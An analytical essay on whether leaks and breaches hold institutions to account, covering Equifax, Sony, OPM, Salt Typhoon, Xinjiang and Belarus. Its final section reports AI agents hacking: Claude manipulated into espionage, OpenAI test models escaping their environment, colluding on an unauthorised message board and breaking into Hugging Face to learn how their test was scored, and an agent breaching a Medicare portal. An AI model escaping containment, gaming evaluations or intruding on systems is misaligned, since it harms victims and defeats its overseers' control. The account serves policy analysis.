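The chilling effect entrenches an agency only if it outweighs the opposition the same leak creates. In the United States it probably did not, since disapproval grew and Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records. But Penney knew of little evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia. In a country where the police arrest people for what they read, a leak about surveillance could frighten far more people, and the rulers might welcome the publicity.

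## Corporate breaches: share prices, penalties and published emails

A breach could discipline a company even if no court acts, because customers can leave and investors can sell their shares. People can't opt out of a government's surveillance in the same way. Some breaches, such as thefts of customers' card numbers, show how much a company suffers for failing to protect other people. Others, in which intruders publish directors' emails, show what happens when outsiders can see how the company itself behaves.

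Most research is about breaches of customer data, because they are common and companies must usually report them by law. Many are intrusions but not forced leaks, since the thieves use or sell the data without publishing it.

### Share prices and executives' pay

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) covers 307 attacks on American companies from 2005 to 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal information. An event study of 165 of these attacks found that the companies' shares fell by 0.84% more over three days than the market's movements would predict. The average company in the sample was worth about $59 billion, so an earlier version of the paper, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), put the loss at $495 million per attack.

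Share prices fell 1.09% when the thieves took financial data, such as Social Security or card numbers. They did not fall significantly when the thieves took only other data, such as medical records or emails. The comparison is not very reliable, because there were only 47 attacks of the second kind, but it suggests that investors care much more about what a breach will cost the company than about how badly it hurts the people whose data was stolen.

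The direct costs seem far too small to explain the losses. In 75 cases where the shares fell, shareholders lost about $104 billion, and known expenses such as investigations and penalties came to roughly 1% of that. Kamiya and colleagues attribute most of the rest to lost reputation. This probably overstates the reputational damage, because they selected cases in which the price had dropped, so some of the loss had other causes, and they had expense figures for only 21 of the 75. Even in those 21, direct costs explained only about 7% of the loss.

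Chief executives faced only minor penalties. The bonus share of their pay fell by five percentage points compared with that at similar companies that had not been attacked, but their total pay did not change significantly. Boards replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which give executives less reason to take risks. Boards also became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk explicitly. The 2018 version cites a study by Hilary, Segal and Zhang that found no significant change in how often executives left after a breach.

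Newer studies mostly find a modest average loss. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 63 studies with an average abnormal return of −0.95%. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found a larger average fall of 3.07% after 54 announcements under an American rule that requires listed companies to report serious incidents. The standard deviation of those returns was 9.36 percentage points, so many of the companies' shares probably rose.

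ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) reports share-price losses that lasted for months and peaked at more than 8% in some groups of companies. ISS-Corporate is a consultancy that advises companies on cyber risk. Its figures are only correlations, and many other things can push down a share price over several months.

Company accounts avoid some of the problems with share prices. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, compared 338 attacked companies with similar ones over the following year. After data breaches, companies' liabilities rose by up to 13% as they borrowed to repair and upgrade their systems, but operating income showed no lasting fall. Ransomware, which locks a company out of its computers until it pays, cut operating income in the third and fourth quarters after the attack. Being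 unable to operate seems to hurt a company more than having its customers' data exposed.

### Whether it helps to tell the victims

California began requiring companies to tell people about stolen data in 2003, and 45 states had such laws by the end of 2009. These laws make an intrusion public without publishing what the intruders took. Supporters hoped that victims, once notified, could freeze their credit or cancel their cards, and that embarrassed companies would improve their security.

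In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared changes in identity-theft complaints between states that had passed a disclosure law and states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity theft, so the total would have fallen by only about 2%.

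The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the data are complaints that victims chose to make to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A person who receives a warning letter may check a bank statement, find a fraud and report it, which would make a useful law look less effective. Counting breaches instead would not help. Romanosky and colleagues explain in an earlier draft that reported breaches rise after a law passes simply because companies have to report them.

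Researchers still disagree about whether data breach notification laws work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls their effectiveness "far from settled". Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research that separates laws by their details, such as whether companies must also tell a regulator and whether victims can sue. These differences matter for accountability because a regulator can punish a company, while notifying customers carries no penalty in itself.

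Companies have often paid less than their victims lost. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, estimated what people lose to identity theft after a breach, including money, time and medical bills. Even their lowest estimates were five times the settlement for the 2009 breach at the payment processor Heartland and 16 times the settlement for the 2013 breach at the retailer Target. The gap has since narrowed, partly because chip cards and better fraud detection have reduced the losses from each theft.

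### Equifax

Equifax is one of the three big American credit bureaus, which collect people's debt records and sell them to lenders. Between May and July 2017, intruders used a known flaw in its website software to copy the personal information of 147 million people. The company announced the breach in September, and its shares lost a third of their value within a week.

The chief executive and the heads of technology and security soon left. Another executive went to prison for four months for selling his shares before the public knew about the breach. In 2020 the United States charged four members of China's military with stealing the files, which nobody has published.

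In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million if claims were high, to settle with federal agencies and the states. It also had to get an outside security assessment every two years, according to the announcement reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Press Announcement from the Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC says up to $425 million of this was for the people affected, which is less than $3 each.

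People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead of more monitoring. But the settlement set aside only $31 million for this at first, enough to pay about 248,000 people in full, or one in 600 of those affected. So many applied that the FTC warned they might get "far less" than $125 (Law, 2019, *Equifax Settlement Payouts Will Disappoint, FTC Warns*). Alkarmi and colleagues estimate that the breach cost its victims between $264 million and $1.72 billion, so it is unclear whether the settlement covered the harm.

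Equifax's shares regained almost 90% of their loss within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data breach?* (2018). Quarterly revenue had reached a record $877 million, and clients had not left en masse. Congress made credit freezes free but passed no major data protection law. According to Fortune (2023), the shares had risen to 34% above their level before the breach, and the company's total expenses were close to $3 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by more than 75% in that time, so Equifax's shareholders did worse than the market, though higher interest rates had also hurt its mortgage business.

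Equifax kept its place in the market after the breach. In July 2026, Equifax (2026) announced that it would buy Círculo de Crédito, a Mexican credit bureau. Its third-quarter revenue was $1.693 billion, nearly double the 2018 record. Revenue had grown 10% from a year earlier, despite what Equifax (2026) called a challenging American mortgage market.

Equifax recovered partly because its customers were banks, whose own data was not at risk, rather than the people in its files. An angry borrower can't make Equifax delete her credit history, and her bank will probably keep using the company.

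### Four companies whose own records came out

The leak of a company's internal records can end it, as happened to Mossack Fonseca. Four earlier hacks had very different results.

| Company | What the records showed | Job or licence lost | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBGary Federal, 2011 | A proposal to sabotage WikiLeaks | Its chief executive resigned | Congress held no inquiry |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Unequal pay and a campaign against Google | Its co-chair left | Employees sued and settled for up to $8 million |
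| Hacking Team, 2015 | Spyware sales to repressive governments | It lost its general export licence | Prosecutors did not identify the intruder |
| Ashley Madison, 2015 | Fake profiles and a deletion service that kept data | Its chief executive resigned | It paid $1.66 million to regulators and $11.2 million to settle users' claims |

HBGary Federal's chief executive, Aaron Barr, told the Financial Times in February 2011 that he had identified leading members of Anonymous. The group then broke into the company's servers and published tens of thousands of its emails. The emails included a proposal, written with the technology companies Palantir and Berico, to help Bank of America deal with an expected WikiLeaks release. The proposal suggested sending WikiLeaks forged documents to discredit it, attacking its computers and pressuring supporters such as Glenn Greenwald.

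Barr resigned within the month. Some Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation, but the Republican chairman of the relevant committee refused. Palantir apologised and later became one of the American government's main software suppliers. A sister company, HBGary, had its emails published too, though it had apparently played no part in the plan.

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments software for spying on phones and computers. Its leaked files showed that it had sold to Sudan, although it had told United Nations investigators that it had no current business there. Cyprus's intelligence chief resigned within a week because the files showed that his service was a customer. In 2016 Italy withdrew the company's general export licence, so it needed permission for each sale outside the EU. Italy did this after the Italian student Giulio Regeni was murdered in Egypt, a Hacking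 Team customer, and the murder may have influenced the decision as much as the leak did.

The leak also hurt people with no connection to the spyware trade. Hacking Team's files described flaws in Adobe Flash, a program then on most computers, that Adobe did not know about. Within days, criminals were using the flaws to attack ordinary people. Hacking Team itself survived. A new owner bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky found Memento's spyware in use again.

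Ashley Madison was a dating site for people who wanted affairs. Hackers demanded that its owner shut it down, and when the company refused, they published details of more than 30 million accounts along with the chief executive's emails. The files showed that the site had charged $19 to delete a profile but had kept some of the person's data. They also helped show that many of the women's profiles were fake. The FTC and several states won a judgement of $17.5 million but accepted a tenth of that because the company could not pay more.

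Users suffered much more. Blackmailers wrote to them, and at least one user, a pastor in New Orleans, killed himself and mentioned the leak in his note. The site did not check email addresses, so some of the people listed had never joined. Even the users who had cheated on their partners had not caused the fraud that the leak exposed, and their families had done nothing wrong.

In three of the four cases, a top executive lost their job because of the leak within about three months, much sooner than most of the penalties for the Panama Papers. The pressure came largely from boards, clients and embarrassment. No court convicted anyone of the conduct that the records exposed, much of which was probably legal or hard to prosecute. A company's board can dismiss an executive for embarrassing it, but it has little reason to change a business that still makes money.

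### Sony's emails on pay and on Google

The Sony Pictures hack was far more destructive than the other three. In November 2014 intruders wiped many of the studio's computers and began publishing its files, including unreleased films and about 47,000 Social Security numbers. The FBI blamed North Korea, which had objected to *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill its leader. The studio's co-chair, Amy Pascal, left with a generous production deal from Sony in February 2015, after the press published her racially insensitive jokes about President Obama.

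Some of the emails showed that the leading men in *American Hustle* were to receive 9% of certain profits, while Jennifer Lawrence and Amy Adams were to receive 7%. Lawrence later wrote that she had been angry with herself for giving up too early in the negotiation. Charlize Theron said that another studio agreed when she asked for the same pay as her male co-star on her next film.

These actors didn't need a court or a parliament, because the leak gave them information they could use in their own negotiations. Few employees have as much bargaining power. A payroll clerk who learns that a colleague earns more can ask for a raise, but the studio can more easily do without the clerk. California passed a stronger equal pay law in October 2015, and the emails gave its supporters a famous example. But the state's women legislators had made equal pay a priority for other reasons too, so the leak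 probably contributed only a little.

Other emails described a plan by the big studios and their trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), against Google, which they called "Goliath" and accused of helping people find pirated films. The studios discussed spending $500,000 a year on legal support for state attorneys general who might investigate Google. The press also discovered that the MPAA's lawyers had written most of a letter that Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, had sent to the company.

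In October 2014 Hood had sent Google a 79-page subpoena. Google sued him days after the emails became public and used them to argue that he was working for the film industry. A federal judge blocked the subpoena in March 2015. An appeals court lifted the order the next year because Google had sued too early, but Hood then withdrew the subpoena, and the two sides dropped the case.

The leak exposed an industry's hidden influence over a public official and probably helped to end his investigation of Google. Hood stayed in office until 2020, and nobody penalised the MPAA. Google, a much larger company than any of the studios, benefited most, though Hood may have had good reasons to investigate it, whoever wrote his letters. A leak can therefore constrain one powerful institution while freeing another from scrutiny.

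### Facebook's research and the trials of 2026

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, then identified herself on television. She largely met Sagar's conditions for a justified leak, and she did not post customers' data online. In one internal study, about a third of the teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse.

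Facebook soon paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. It also closed some internal safety discussions to most staff. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that after the leak the company, by then called Meta, had let lawyers screen or block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this. If the employees' account is right, the company's response is a good example of Assange's secrecy tax, though children suffered from it too, because the company learned less about how its products might harm them.

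Several big cases against Meta have since gone to trial. In 2025 the FTC tried to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost. That case was about competition, so Haugen's documents had little bearing on it.

The trials of March 2026 were much closer to her subject. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and harmed children's mental health (Lee, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's mental health problems. The New Mexico jury awarded $375 million and the Los Angeles jury $6 million (TheWrap, *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*, 2026). Meta has appealed against the Los Angeles verdict (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

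The states' case opened on 18 August, and Meta settled with 47 states eight days later. It agreed to add child-safety measures and pay $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The more exact figure is $16.68 billion, and the trial covered the claims of 29 states, according to Novak Jones's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). The sum is about a tenth of Meta's revenue for 2024, and other lawsuits continue.

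Internal documents were central to the jury trials. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that jurors in Los Angeles saw documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. In New Mexico, according to Newsday, jurors reviewed a large amount of Meta's correspondence and heard from former employees turned whistleblowers.

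But lawyers can obtain such papers through discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant files, so they did not have to rely on Haugen's copies. There is no good evidence that her documents decided either verdict or the settlement. Her leak more likely helped to start the cases. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the first stories, and most of the states sued in 2023. Courts could then compel Meta to produce far more documents than one employee could take, and to let its opponents question the people who wrote them.

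### Whether breaches favour large companies

Some people argue that breaches help big companies at the expense of small ones. Security and compliance have large fixed costs because a company with a thousand customers may need almost the same lawyers and software as one with a million. American notification laws add to these costs. They apply according to where the customer lives, so a small online shop that sells nationwide may have to follow the laws of fifty states after a single breach.

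Some cases fit this argument. Equifax could absorb $3 billion in expenses. The American Medical Collection Agency, a small debt collector, lost the data of more than 20 million patients. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, after $3.8 million had been spent on sending notices and the largest clients had left. HBGary Federal did not survive its leak, while its much bigger partner Palantir prospered. But these are a few well-known cases, and the debt collector's clients could leave easily, whereas lenders had few substitutes for Equifax.

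The best statistical evidence partly contradicts this. In Kamiya and colleagues' sample, attackers were more likely to hit large companies, and sales growth fell after attacks at large companies but not at small ones. Competitors did not seem to benefit, since their shares also fell, by 0.37% over three days. Investors apparently took the attack as bad news for the whole industry. But the sample includes only listed companies, so even its small ones are much larger than a typical start-up or family business.

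There is better evidence that privacy regulation can favour incumbents. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, the economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that Google's relative share grew. But the regulation covers much more than breaches, so this shows only that compliance costs can concentrate a market.

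Breaches may also strengthen the companies that sell protection. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones. By 2022, the attacked organisations had moved further towards large security suppliers with a broad range of products. After an attack, a company may reasonably prefer a well-known supplier, but if many do the same, smaller suppliers will struggle. The study did not measure whether the security market as a whole became more concentrated.

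The claim that breaches favour incumbents is plausible but has weak support. A proper test would follow thousands of small private companies after breaches and compare how many closed, and who took their customers, with what happened to large ones. None of these studies does that. Equifax's recovery shows that a company with captive data can keep its position after a disastrous breach, but the breach did not strengthen that position.

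## Who intrudes and what gets published: states, activists and AI agents

Government hackers seldom publish what they steal, because publication would show the target what they know and let it change its codes, move its spies or warn its staff. The Chinese military hackers accused of copying Equifax's files, for example, never published them. Russia's release of Democratic emails in 2016 was famous partly because such releases are rare.

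It is hard to say exactly how rare publication is. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* records 13,327 events from 2014 to 2023, most commonly attacks meant to steal information. But its summary figures do not separate thefts that led to publication from those that did not. Any such count would also miss undetected thefts, making publication look more common than it is. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) lists hack-and-leak as one of eight types of politically relevant attack, separate from ordinary data theft. It also shows that many intruders are not after records. More than 69% of the operations attributed to Russian groups in 2025 included some disruption, and in April of that year Russian-linked hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours.

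### Personnel files and phone records

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's staff records, announced two data thefts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, the first exposed the records of about 4.2 million current and former employees. The second exposed background checks on 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million non-applicants, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" and added that American spies would have done the same. China denied responsibility.

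The files could help identify American spies even if they did not name any. According to War on the Rocks, some intelligence agencies ran their own background checks, so a supposed diplomat missing from OPM's files was probably a spy. Suppose an embassy has 100 American staff, including ten CIA officers who are absent from the files. If poor record-keeping also left out 5% of the other 90, a missing person would have about a 70% chance of being a CIA officer.

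The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy for this reason, according to DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing*. The Council on Foreign Relations was less alarmed and argued that the United States could limit the damage because it knew what the thieves had taken. Both may be right, but withdrawing officers to limit the damage is itself a loss.

It is less clear how much China gained. Three former officials told Zach Dorfman, for Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, that around 2013 Chinese agents began to identify undercover CIA officers abroad, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. The officials suspected that China had combined OPM's files with stolen travel and health records. But DW dates the OPM thefts to 2014 and 2015, which would be too late to explain the identifications in 2013. Foreign Policy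 reports that American officials had noticed a first OPM hack in 2012, but it is unclear which files the intruders had by then.

There is firmer evidence that foreign governments used stolen data in general. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, confirmed on the record that those governments had "absolutely" used breached data to unmask American agents, according to *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies*.

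The theft made OPM answer for its poor security. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, stepped down within weeks. A House committee blamed the agency, whose inspector general had warned of weak systems since at least 2005, SecurityWeek reported. The committee also concluded that nobody could undo the loss or would ever know the files' full intelligence value, according to FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). The thieves faced no comparable consequences. The Congressional Research Service thought criminal charges unlikely because the United States treats the theft of government secrets as ordinary spying.

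A second Chinese operation targeted telephone networks. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The group, known as Salt Typhoon, had been active since at least 2019. FBI official Michael Machtinger said in February 2026 that it had stolen information from well over a million Americans and that China would presumably keep it "in perpetuity", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). He did not know what China planned to do with the data.

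The hackers also reached the portals through which American investigators send phone companies court orders for wiretaps. Intelligence agencies use the same portals for some foreign surveillance, so the hackers could get an idea of which Chinese operatives the United States was watching, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). American law requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, and the system built for this purpose gave a rival government a way to protect its spies. The FBI, which has often complained about encryption, joined other agencies in urging Americans to use encrypted messaging apps.

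### Phone companies after Salt Typhoon

The phone companies have faced few consequences. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, ruled that they had a legal duty to secure their networks. A new Republican majority repealed the ruling that November. The FCC (2025) called it unlawful and ineffective, and said that the companies had improved their security after months of talks. Gomez (2025) dissented in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, arguing that voluntary cooperation leaves no standard for judging a company after the next breach. Her objection is strong, because a regulator can hardly punish a company for failing to do something it was never required to do.

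Congress also had trouble getting information. AT&T and Verizon admitted that they had outside assessments of their security but refused to give them to Senator Maria Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Mandiant, which wrote the assessments, also refused her request for them, apparently on the companies' instructions. The Chinese government may therefore know more about weaknesses in American phone networks than the senators who oversee them.

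CISA also withheld a 2022 report it had commissioned, which warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks. A lawsuit forced its release four years later, according to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the intrusions. This is doubtful, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not got in through the best-known weakness described in the report. One of them said the hackers had used it only for early scouting.

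*Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had a large presence in American networks after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That is weak evidence of involvement, because internet traffic passes through many companies' equipment. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who made a similar objection (Chen, 2026, *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*).

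### Coercion by secrets that stay secret

A leaker gains influence by making files public, but a blackmailer has influence only while they stay secret. A threat to publish works if exposure would hurt the victim more than obeying would, and if the victim believes that obeying will keep the blackmailer quiet. The second condition is hard to meet because the blackmailer can easily keep a copy and make further demands.

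Blackmail victims can escape by confessing first. Suppose a foreign spy threatens to reveal a defence official's casino debts. If the ministry helps staff who report their debts, the official can tell a supervisor and the threat becomes much weaker. But if it dismisses them, the official has a strong reason to do what the spy wants.

The OPM files are less useful for blackmail than many people feared, because applicants had already told the government about their debts, illnesses and affairs. A spy could not threaten to reveal those things to their employer, but could still threaten to tell a spouse or the press. PBS's *Officials say second hack exposed military intel data* pointed out that the forms also listed relatives abroad, whom a foreign government could threaten directly.

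Foreign Policy reports that Chinese and Russian agents approached the spouses of American officials whose sensitive work should have been hard to discover, and that Chinese operatives tried to entrap one official's wife while she was on a school trip with her children. It reports no case in which an official gave in to blackmail based on the stolen files, but this proves little, since both the official and the blackmailer would want to hide it.

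Criminals use the same kind of threat more openly. In August 2025 hackers broke into Miljödata, which runs computer systems for Swedish local governments, and demanded 1.5 bitcoins, or about €135,000. In mid-September the data of 1.5 million Swedes appeared online. Criminal groups sometimes have to carry out their threats so that the next victim will pay, but a spy agency can keep stolen data for years and never publish it.

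Coercion does make an institution accountable, but to a foreign government or a criminal gang, and the institution often helps keep the arrangement secret.

Secret discoveries can also help the institution that was penetrated. Between 2010 and about 2012, China broke up a network of CIA informants inside its government. According to Foreign Policy's sources, Chinese investigators learned that the CIA had been paying the bribes its informants needed to win promotion. Former American officials think this added to the fears behind Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which began in late 2012 and also consolidated his power. Because the discovery was secret, the party's leaders could choose whom to punish and when, and they avoided a public scandal that might have embarrassed the whole party.

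### Xinjiang and Belarus

Activists who break into government systems usually want to publish what they take. An anonymous hacker took the Xinjiang Police Files from police computers in Xinjiang, in western China. The files reached the researcher Adrian Zenz, and a group of news organisations published them in May 2022. They included photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, the youngest aged 15, and instructions to shoot people who tried to escape from the camps, which China had described as vocational schools.

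The files seem to have changed very little inside China. The government called them a smear, censors kept them from most Chinese readers, and no official is known to have lost a job over them. Chen Quanguo, the party secretary who had built up the camps, had already left Xinjiang the previous December.

Officials had responded to earlier leaks more by protecting the system than by reforming it. After foreign newspapers published other secret documents from Xinjiang in November 2019, the Associated Press reported that local officials were deleting data and destroying papers. In December 2019 the regional governor announced that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Some camps did close, but courts had also sentenced very large numbers of people to prison, so at least some of the detention had moved from camps to prisons. The files published in 2022 stop at the end of 2018, and the BBC suggested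 that an order to tighten encryption in early 2019 may have prevented the hacker from getting later ones.

Foreign governments reacted more. The German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, asked her Chinese counterpart for a transparent investigation, and within days Germany refused to guarantee a company's investments in China because of the company's connection with Xinjiang. The press identified the company as Volkswagen. But the most important American measure, a law that presumes goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, had passed five months before the leak. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that China may have committed crimes against humanity in the region. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the finding.

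The files also helped Uyghurs abroad, some of whom recognised relatives they had not heard from in years, though this does nothing to restrain the police. Publication also exposed the people in the photographs, whom nobody could ask for permission.

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans formed in 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a disputed election and the police beat and jailed protesters. In 2021 the group said it had copied the interior ministry's databases, including passport records and police recordings of tapped phone calls. It used death records to argue that many more Belarusians had died during the Covid pandemic than the government admitted. Former police officers in exile helped the group understand what to look for, so this was partly an insider operation.

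Belarus offers some of the best evidence for Assange's secrecy tax. Lukashenko reportedly told officials in 2021 that if they could not protect information on their computers, they should write it by hand and keep it in a drawer. A police force that works on paper is slower, as Assange predicted, but it can still arrest people. The authorities declared the group a terrorist organisation, and Lukashenko claimed almost 87% of the vote in January 2025, when Belarus held more than a thousand political prisoners.

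The group has also tried disruption. In January 2022 it attacked the state railway's computers, demanding the release of 50 prisoners and the departure of Russian troops. Neither happened, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

Exiled journalists have used the group's data to investigate officials and companies that evade sanctions. These investigations threaten Belarusian officers who hope to travel or keep money in Europe much more than those who plan to stay in Minsk. Both cases fit the pattern of the Panama Papers, in which backlash was most common where the press was least free.

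### AI agents as intruders

The Cyber Partisans needed skilled volunteers and several years. AI now does much of this work. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Some of the information that Claude reported as secret was already public.

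Apart from its use of AI, this was ordinary spying. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the victims it had identified, but it did not name them publicly, so their customers and voters could not ask what had been taken.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, without any person choosing the target. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of the models, one of them unreleased, when they got out of their test environment. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote soon afterwards in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that they took thousands of actions over several days and aimed to steal the answers to the test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the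 agents' main purpose seemed instead to be to learn how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

These agents were trying to do well on a test, so they had no reason to publish Hugging Face's records. The public got its information about OpenAI from the two companies, which chose to disclose the break-in. Toner argues that no existing policy on the most advanced models would have required them to tell even the government.

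In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, so for three months no minister or regulator could question OpenAI about it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

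People can also deliberately direct such agents at an AI company. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no source code, conversations or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward scheme for people who find flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

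That argument was about security and research ethics, not whether Anthropic's messages contained evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic had to explain how outsiders got in, but not how it treats its staff or trains its models. If Cathedral had been a rival company or a foreign spy agency, it could have read the same messages and told nobody.

### Who is protected first

AI can also find flaws for defenders to fix, and whoever gets the best model first has an advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

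Anthropic, a private company, decided who would get this head start. There is a good case for starting with the partners it chose. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village school gets the repair in its next update, and Anthropic could not have checked every such school's intentions. But the partners also protect their own records first. A repair to Windows does nothing for a clinic whose ten-year-old booking system nobody maintains, and a small newspaper may not install updates for months.

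Its value depended on what the model could do. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unsure whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. The proven gain was therefore in exploiting flaws, a skill that attackers need more than defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can repair it. It still helps defenders somewhat, because a working attack shows them which of many reported flaws to repair first.

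The head start was also short. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous version had scored only 33%. The test does not show whether Kimi matches Mythos. But Moonshot can't block dangerous requests once the model runs on somebody else's computer.

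Large software companies could use two months well because they had engineers ready to fix flaws. Most other institutions had to wait for those fixes, and attackers had similar tools before many of these institutions had the fixes in place.

### Official responses

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Of all the responses, this one comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a court can demand internal records, hear OpenAI's defence and impose a penalty. Meta's trials suggest that those records could reveal much more than the original disclosure. But the case has barely started. By November, Australia's government was also planning stricter rules, but they were not yet binding.

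The US government has mostly sought earlier access to new models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the executive order denies creating one.

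AI companies now answer more to the president's officials, but it is unclear whether those officials answer to anyone else for how they use this power. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing scheme. Checks before release would have missed part of the problem at OpenAI, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal use. Toner suggests testing companies' best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually placing government examiners inside the companies, as regulators already do at large banks.

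According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face attack and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the results. METR's own investigation of the attack corrected the first account of what the agents were doing, a correction that might never have appeared in a press release. Fortune reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. However, METR can't fine anyone and depends on companies for access.

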